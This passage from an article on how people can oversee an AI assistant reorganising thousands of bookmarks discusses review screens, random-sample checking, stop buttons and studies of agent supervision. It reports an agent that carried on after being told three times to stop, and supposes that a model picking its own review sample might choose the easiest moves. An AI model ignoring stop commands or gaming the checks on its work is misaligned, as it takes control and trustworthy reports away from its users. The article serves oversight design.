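Editing improved one flawed plan but made some of the good ones worse. All three correct plans started with the top score of 5, and their average scores fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. In the alarm task, the assistant succeeded 95 per cent of the time when nobody intervened and 75 per cent when people edited the plan but couldn't correct the steps.

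Checking each step was most useful in the trip task, where the plan was correct but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6 per cent with no user involvement to only 23 per cent when people could correct the steps. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54 per cent with no involvement and 56 per cent with both kinds of involvement, and involvement made the work more tiring.

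The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old in 2025, so current assistants would make fewer of these mistakes. One flaw also broke a rule that was specific to the study's software and that participants had learned in a short tutorial. Users have known for years what their own bookmark folders, such as Woodworking, are for, so they should be better at spotting a bad folder plan than someone new to the software would be at spotting a badly formatted bank transfer.

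Even a good plan doesn't show where each bookmark will go. A user may approve "put recipes in Recipes" without realising that the assistant counts restaurant pages as recipes. He et al. suggest letting the agent do a trial run first, so that people can review the plan and the results together. They didn't test this, but a dry run of a bookmark clean-up would let users check both in much the same way.

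### Making a long list easier to check

The software can also arrange the proposed changes so that unusual ones stand out. Grouping them by old folder, new folder and type of change turns thousands of lines into a few dozen. A review screen might begin like this:

```
Unsorted → Travel        412 bookmarks     9 doubtful
Unsorted → Recipes       265 bookmarks    31 doubtful
Woodworking → Travel       1 bookmark      1 doubtful
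Any folder → Trash        18 bookmarks     each has a copy elsewhere
```

The third line is the most interesting because the assistant is proposing to remove something from a folder the user made. In an ungrouped list of 3,000 lines, it would be easy to miss. If the full list were sorted into 60 groups and the user spent 20 seconds on each, the review would take 20 minutes.

The approval screen should describe results, not commands. A user can easily judge "Move 1 bookmark from Woodworking to Travel" but not "run `update_bookmarks` with these values". A short summary can also hide mistakes. If the assistant mistakes restaurant pages for recipes, the line for Recipes looks normal until the user opens it and sees the titles.

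Opening every group would leave the user with most of the work, so it helps to list the doubtful bookmarks first. In Anthropic's test, people caught more problems at the start of a session than after 50 prompts, which suggests that the hardest decisions should come while the reviewer is fresh. This works only if the model can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. It may wrongly label a page full of dishes as a recipe with high confidence, and such errors would end up at the bottom of the list.

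Deletions need their own confirmation, so that a user who approves 412 moves to Travel doesn't delete 18 bookmarks with the same click. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise recommends matching the check to the consequences. High-impact actions would need a preview or explicit approval, while low-risk ones might need only a log and a check afterwards. It also recommends drafts, dry runs and a recycle bin wherever possible. These are design proposals, and even with a separate prompt for the deletion in Yan's experiment, over a third of the people who decided on every action approved it.

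In that experiment, though, every action had a prompt, so the deletion didn't stand out. A confirmation that appears only for deletions might get more attention. The software could also require a different response, such as typing the number of bookmarks to delete, which at least prevents someone from approving by reflex.

Trying the assistant on one folder lets the user check real results before the rest of the library changes. Almost any assistant could sort a folder of Python tutorials well, so 50 random bookmarks from Unsorted, which would include some restaurants and some pages titled "Home", are a better test. The user can see from the trial how the assistant interprets their categories, but a longer session can still go wrong in ways that a short one doesn't.

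### Checking a random sample

A user who can't read 3,000 moves can check some of them and estimate how many of the others are wrong. Suppose someone picks 60 at random and finds no errors. If 5 per cent of all the moves were wrong, each random pick would have a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the chance of 60 correct picks in a row would be

```
0.95^60 ≈ 0.046
```

or just under 5 per cent. Statisticians would therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is no higher than about 5 per cent. That still allows 150 misfiled bookmarks among the 3,000.

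When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by its size gives a good approximation of this upper limit. A larger sample lowers the limit but takes longer:

| Moves checked, with no errors found | Error rate it still allows | Wrong moves among 3,000 | Time at 4 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 150 | 4 minutes |
| 150 | 2% | 60 | 10 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 30 | 20 minutes |

These are upper limits, so the true number of errors may well be much lower, but they hold only if the user recognises every mistake in the sample. If the user notices only half, the error rate could still be about 10 per cent, or 300 bookmarks, even when all 60 moves look correct. It therefore makes sense to spend more than 4 seconds on each bookmark and open the page if necessary, which is manageable for a sample of 60.

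Ordinary software should pick the sample of moves for the user to check, drawing from across the whole list. The first 60 moves might all concern the same topic, and if the model picked the sample, it might choose the moves that were easiest for it.

A random sample is good for estimating the total number of errors but can miss a small group of related ones. If the assistant has put 30 restaurant pages into Recipes, they make up 1 per cent of the 3,000 moves, and a sample of 60 has about a 55 per cent chance of including none of them. Checking three bookmarks from each group on the review screen would be more likely to reveal the mistake if the restaurant pages formed their own group. The calculation above wouldn't apply to that sample, because it would over-represent small groups.

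The best time to check a sample is before the assistant applies the changes, when mistakes can be corrected without undoing anything. If the sample contains three restaurants in the wrong folder, the user can explain the rule once, have the assistant revise the list, and draw a new sample. The old sample would show only whether the assistant had fixed the errors the user pointed out.

### Watching and stepping in

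People can also supervise an agent without approving its actions in advance. In Anthropic's usage data, people with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by Claude). More experienced users interrupted it in about 9 per cent, even though they also approved actions automatically more often. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each step to watching and intervening, and hadn't given up control. It opposes rules requiring people to approve every action.

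Interviews with programmers support part of this argument. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) spoke to 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of supervision: setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the results. Counting only the developers' clicks on "approve" would miss most of this supervision.

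But users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In about a third, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, people had received enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

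Experience with agents may not make people better at finding hidden mistakes either. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between how much participants had used such tools and how many mistakes they fixed. Skill in the subject did matter. The six Python beginners fixed 17 per cent of the mistakes and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though these groups were small. This is mildly encouraging for bookmark libraries, because the owner knows best where things belong.

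Programming is also unusually easy to supervise, as Anthropic acknowledges. A program that doesn't work often produces an error message, and programmers can run tests, but a bookmark in the wrong folder produces no error message. A single tool call can also move 40 bookmarks before the user has finished reading what the assistant is about to do, so the user may be too late to stop it.

Watching an agent can be hard work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent as it used websites with manipulative designs, such as terms hidden at the bottom of a page. Supervision helped, mainly because people often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they had to follow the agent's written plan and its actions in two separate panels, and eight participants said they switched back and forth and often missed things. Participants also became less aware of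 the manipulative designs and felt less in control.

Some developers require a person to watch the assistant work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a "watch mode" in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, which required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. This prevents the user from leaving during a clean-up, but it can't guarantee that they notice when a bookmark is put in the wrong folder.

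Anyone who relies on watching the agent also needs a stop button that works. Yue sent her agent three messages telling it to stop, and it carried on. A proper stop button makes the surrounding software refuse any further tool calls, whatever the model produces next, instead of passing the model a message. The software should then show which changes it has made and which it has cancelled, so the user knows where the clean-up ended.

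The software can also stop on its own. In auto mode, Claude Code hands control back to the user after a classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A bookmark service could apply a similar rule to the user's corrections. If someone moves three restaurant bookmarks out of the Recipes folder while the assistant is still sorting, the software could pause its remaining moves into that folder and ask about them together.

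To review changes afterwards, users need a log they can read. Software can undo a change using a list of ID numbers, but a person needs entries such as "Ramen in Fukuoka: from Unsorted to Recipes", and a way to filter them by folder and date. The log also has to stay available, since the user might not miss a bookmark for a year. Stella's saved chats are a poor substitute, because Raindrop.io currently displays only the 100 most recent. Someone who starts two chats a day would no longer see the record of a clean-up after less than two months.
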